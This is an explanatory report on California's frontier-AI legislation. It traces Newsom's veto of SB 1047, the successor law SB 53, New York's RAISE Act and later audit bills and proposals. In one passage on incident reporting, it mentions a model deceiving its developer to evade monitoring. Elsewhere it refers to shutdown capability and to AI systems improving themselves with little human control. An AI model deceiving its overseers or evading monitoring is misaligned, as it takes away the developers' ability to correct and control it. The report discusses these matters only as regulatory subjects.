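In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill as "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define this phrase, but presumably meant a study of how quickly AI is improving and where that might lead. As a better model, he pointed to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was preparing guidance on national security risks, and to his own administration's study of threats to critical infrastructure.

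The amended bill drew on the same federal work by requiring developers to consider the institute's guidance. Newsom did not mention this requirement, or the one that the Government Operations Agency update the computing thresholds every year to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature.

His criticism applies better to the bill's original numbers, especially the one for fine-tuning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had doubts about the fine-tuning number in June. OpenAI said that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee converted to roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. According to leaked figures, which the committee thought roughly right but not entirely reliable, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

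Yet the bill's fine-tuning threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, was almost a third of the minimum for training a covered model. The committee was not sure that any developer could guarantee the safety of versions fine-tuned with less computing power than that, but the final bill kept the threshold.

Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. His press release also cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety to get more priority. This support is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show that 10^26 or 3 × 10^25 was the right threshold.

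### What Newsom conceded

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and the consequences for bad actors had to be "clear and enforceable". He also thought a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. In saying so, he rejected the main argument of OpenAI, which wanted to leave the subject to the federal government. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, highlighted this last concession on the night of the veto.

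Newsom accepted much of the bill's substance, including its central requirement, a safety protocol. He did not object specifically to the standard of reasonable care, the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions, the audits or the whistleblower protections. Most of his stated objections concerned which models the bill covered and how it selected them. Different coverage criteria could have met many of these objections. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised them "when there was time to make changes".

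Some of the bill's sponsors doubted Newsom's stated reasons. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence" of a wealthy industry. She offered no evidence of any dealings between the companies and the governor. But Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was clearly thinking about the industry's importance to the state.

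### Did the Assembly's work shape the message?

Newsom was evidently describing the amended bill, since he named the Board of Frontier Models but not the Frontier Model Division, which the August amendments had removed. He did not mention the amendments or Anthropic, which had told him in a letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The wording of Newsom's summary is most clearly linked to a Senate document from April. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarised the bill as imposing duties on developers and "those providing the computing power to train such models", and as creating a state entity "to oversee the development of these models". Newsom's summary contains both phrases word for word, though his office may have taken them from a later document that repeated them. The second phrase did not fit the final bill well, because the board's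 main task was by then to approve the agency's regulations and guidance.

Some of Newsom's objections resemble passages in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis. The committee thought that a model trained with only 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and that models ten times larger might prove "completely harmless". It also foresaw that the Legislature might have to change the minimum cost. But the committee thought the remedy was to update the thresholds, and it called the bill a "strong framework".

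The analysis also quoted CalChamber's complaint that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications", which resembles Newsom's objection about deployment. The arguments were therefore already circulating by June, but the resemblance doesn't establish where Newsom found them. CalChamber could have made the same argument to him directly, and nobody traced his objections to the Assembly in the statements issued after the veto.

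The Assembly's amendments mostly changed enforcement, oversight and what developers had to do, and they let the state update the computing thresholds. The bill still used a model's size to decide whether it was covered, which became Newsom's main objection.

The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of that threshold, and the Senate with a reported 30. The Legislature did not override the veto. CalMatters lists the bill as failed, though the last entry in the bill's history, dated 29 September 2024, still lists consideration of the veto as "pending".

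## What laws followed the veto, and what did they keep from SB 1047?

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. This successor to SB 1047 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and follow them. It does not include SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

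### The expert group

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, which he had said SB 1047 lacked. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published their final report on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill and recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to a press release on the California Senate website.

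The California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 quotes the report at length. The experts wanted lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. They also wanted companies to disclose their risk assessments, citing tobacco firms that had concealed what they knew about smoking. Under their proposals, developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could do so voluntarily. Whistleblower protection might also cover reports of conduct that breaks no law, because a company that ignores its own safety policy may be acting legally.

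The experts partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. They thought no single number could identify every dangerous model, and they wanted the state to be able to replace the measure as well as update the figure. But they warned against basing thresholds on a company's size, because small firms, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build powerful models.

### How SB 53 passed

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, five months before the report came out. The bill's official subject line, still the same in July, was "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". Even some opponents of SB 1047 had praised its CalCompute and whistleblower provisions. The Senate passed the new bill 37 to 0.

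In July, Wiener added duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that he ended one message about the changes with "No liability". On 16 July the Assembly privacy committee proposed stricter terms, including yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The delay would give what the California State Assembly's July analysis called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Developers would also have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but they would not need to be able to do so.

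Amendments on the Assembly floor on 5 September removed both of those provisions. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to change who was covered.

The changes were large enough to send the bill back to the privacy committee on 11 September. Wiener told members that the changes followed talks with "stakeholders including the administration", according to the CalMatters transcript. A year earlier, he had complained that the governor's office raised its objections too late. This time the office negotiated before the final vote, which probably helps explain why the text was weaker and why the governor signed it.

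LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the committee approved the bill 12 to 1 and that the Senate concurred by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September. As with SB 1047 in 2024, the bill first passed the Senate with almost no opposition, but a small group of senators voted against it when it returned.

In the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Chayes and Cuéllar wrote that the law "moves us towards" their principles. That wording was fair, because the floor amendments had removed the audits, the bill's strongest form of verification.

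### What survived

The table compares SB 1047 as it went to Newsom in 2024 with the signed text of SB 53, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations, at any cost | Kept in part |
| Companies | Any developer of a covered model | Full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Narrowed |
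| Harms | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or other grave harms | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Narrowed |
| Safety plan | Protocol with required contents, published with redactions | "Frontier AI framework" describing the company's approach, published with redactions | Kept, but looser |
| Unreasonable risk | Developer may not release the model | No rule | Dropped |
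| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No rule | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept, but usually slower |
| Audits | Yearly, from 2026 | No rule | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | Employees of developers and their contractors | Developers' employees who work on serious risks | Narrowed |
| Liability for catastrophe | Duty of reasonable care | No new liability | Dropped |
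| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm | Mostly reduced |
| Court orders | Attorney General may seek one for any violation | No such power | Dropped |
| Customer checks | Computing providers must vet large customers | No rule | Dropped |
| CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster, if funded | The same | Kept |

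SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, for example, but may decide not to use any. It must, however, comply with the framework it publishes.

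If a company spent $200 million on computing power to train a model and published a safety plan much weaker than its competitors', the Attorney General could have asked a court under SB 1047 to order a better plan. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no remedy as long as the company covers the ten subjects, follows its plan and describes it honestly.

SB 53 allows a fine when a company ignores its safety plan, even if nobody has been hurt. SB 1047 would have required actual harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, while SB 1047's penalty could have reached $20 million for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53's fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a company's revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still called the amount excessive for "a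 possible paperwork error".

The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Smaller developers of these models must publish basic facts about each one, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. But the clause on civil penalties covers only large developers, so the Attorney General cannot use it against a smaller company that fails to meet these requirements.

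The duty to report incidents is also narrow. The July draft would have required developers to report any theft of their model weights, but the final law covers theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. By then the state may have lost its best chance to limit the damage, since a thief can copy stolen weights. The law requires no injury for one kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

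The whistleblower section protects fewer people than SB 1047 would have, though employees outside the safety teams can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. The section covers reports of danger from general-purpose models of any size if the employer has trained or begun training a frontier model. Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the employee who made the report every month on any investigation.

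SB 53 added a requirement that large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The summaries could alert the state to a dangerous model before its release.

Victims of a catastrophe could still sue under existing law, which SB 53 leaves in place. They could not rely on SB 1047's explicit duty of reasonable care, but they might be able to use a company's published framework as evidence of what it knew and promised.

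### Anthropic's refused requests

In August 2024 the Legislature refused Anthropic's requests to limit injunctions, remove the customer checks and extend the deadline for reporting incidents to 15 days. SB 53 meets all three, except that emergencies must be reported within 24 hours. It also meets two smaller requests that the Legislature had refused, by replacing the catch-all category of "other grave harms" with a closed list of dangerous conduct and by excluding lawful activity of the federal government.

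The whistleblower rules no longer cover contractors, whom Anthropic had wanted to exclude. Against Anthropic's wishes, employees may still report a substantial danger even if their employer has broken no rule.

SB 53 also resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal in its penalties, which apply mainly to companies that fail to publish a plan, break it or misdescribe it. But Anthropic had paired those light rules with liability after a disaster, when a court would consider the quality of the developer's plan. SB 53 left out the liability, which gives companies less reason to write a demanding plan. A demanding plan also exposes a company to more fines if it falls short.

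Anthropic supported the bill anyway. In its letter to the Legislature, it argued that competition could otherwise tempt companies to "dial back" safety programmes they had adopted voluntarily. This is the best argument for a law that largely codifies existing practice, because a company can no longer quietly drop its safety plan. It can still weaken the plan, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

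### The threshold Newsom had criticised

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it selected models by size, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The new law has no minimum training cost, so it will cover more models as computing becomes cheaper. But it exempts small companies from most of its duties, which goes against the advice of Newsom's own experts about company size. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted that advice when they opposed SB 53.

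Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, raised the same problem on 11 September, pointing out that dangerous developers earning less than $500 million would be "under the radar". Wiener answered that he did not want to burden startups as heavily as Google or Meta. This is a reasonable trade-off, but it does not resolve Newsom's objection.

SB 53 does even less to address the "smaller, specialized models" mentioned in the veto message. It applies only to models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a model built solely to design proteins would probably fall outside the law, however large or dangerous it was. The Legislature conceded in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

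From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and according to the Assembly's analysis, it may propose criteria based on what models can do. This follows the experts' advice to make the metric itself replaceable. Only the Legislature can change the definitions, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency adjust the computing threshold by regulation.

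The delay may already matter, because SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Jared Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026, most of that year's Claude models were trained with fewer.

### New York and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version that passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The agreed text drops the ban and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, like SB 1047's, and creates an office to oversee compliance. Unlike SB 53, it also exempts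 universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

Newsom had presented SB 53 as a model for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with onerous laws. The department set up a task force for the lawsuits in January 2026. The order could not repeal SB 53 by itself, since that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

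### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first year is hard to judge from outside, because the law exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on whistleblower reports. Both will publish only anonymised totals, so the public may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies were involved. The plan for CalCompute is due by the same date, if the state has funded it.

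In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Ziosi, Cuéllar and their co-authors (2026) argued in November that California's choices would affect AI governance well beyond the state.

California took up audits again in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. The law requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a system of independent organisations qualified to assess AI models. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, said it carried out one of the expert group's main recommendations. But the framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

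Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reported that it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), MLex's summary of the governor's statement, also describes two bills.

The two laws could build up the auditing profession, which the Assembly committee found too young in 2025. They do not restore SB 1047's mandatory audits, but they would make such a requirement easier to introduce later.

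### Anthropic asks for more

By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted much stronger rules. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that companies had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and would place independent evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent AI systems from rapidly improving themselves with little human control. Amodei still called a complete pause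 "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei's proposal nearly reverses Anthropic's position on pre-harm enforcement. In July 2024 the company warned that state agencies might misjudge a developer's precautions. The proposal would let the government stop a model before it existed, a power that SB 1047 would not have given California. It also includes audits, which Anthropic had listed among its concerns about the amended bill.

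The change does not necessarily mean that Anthropic was wrong in 2024. Its models were much weaker then, and the new proposal is for a federal law, not a state one. Evaluators working inside the laboratories might also supply some of the expertise that Anthropic thought the government lacked. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. But Anthropic's earlier warning still applies to its own plan, because officials deciding whether to block a training run would have to predict the dangers of an untested model.

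Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought federal legislation might have better prospects in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House could still resist a bill.
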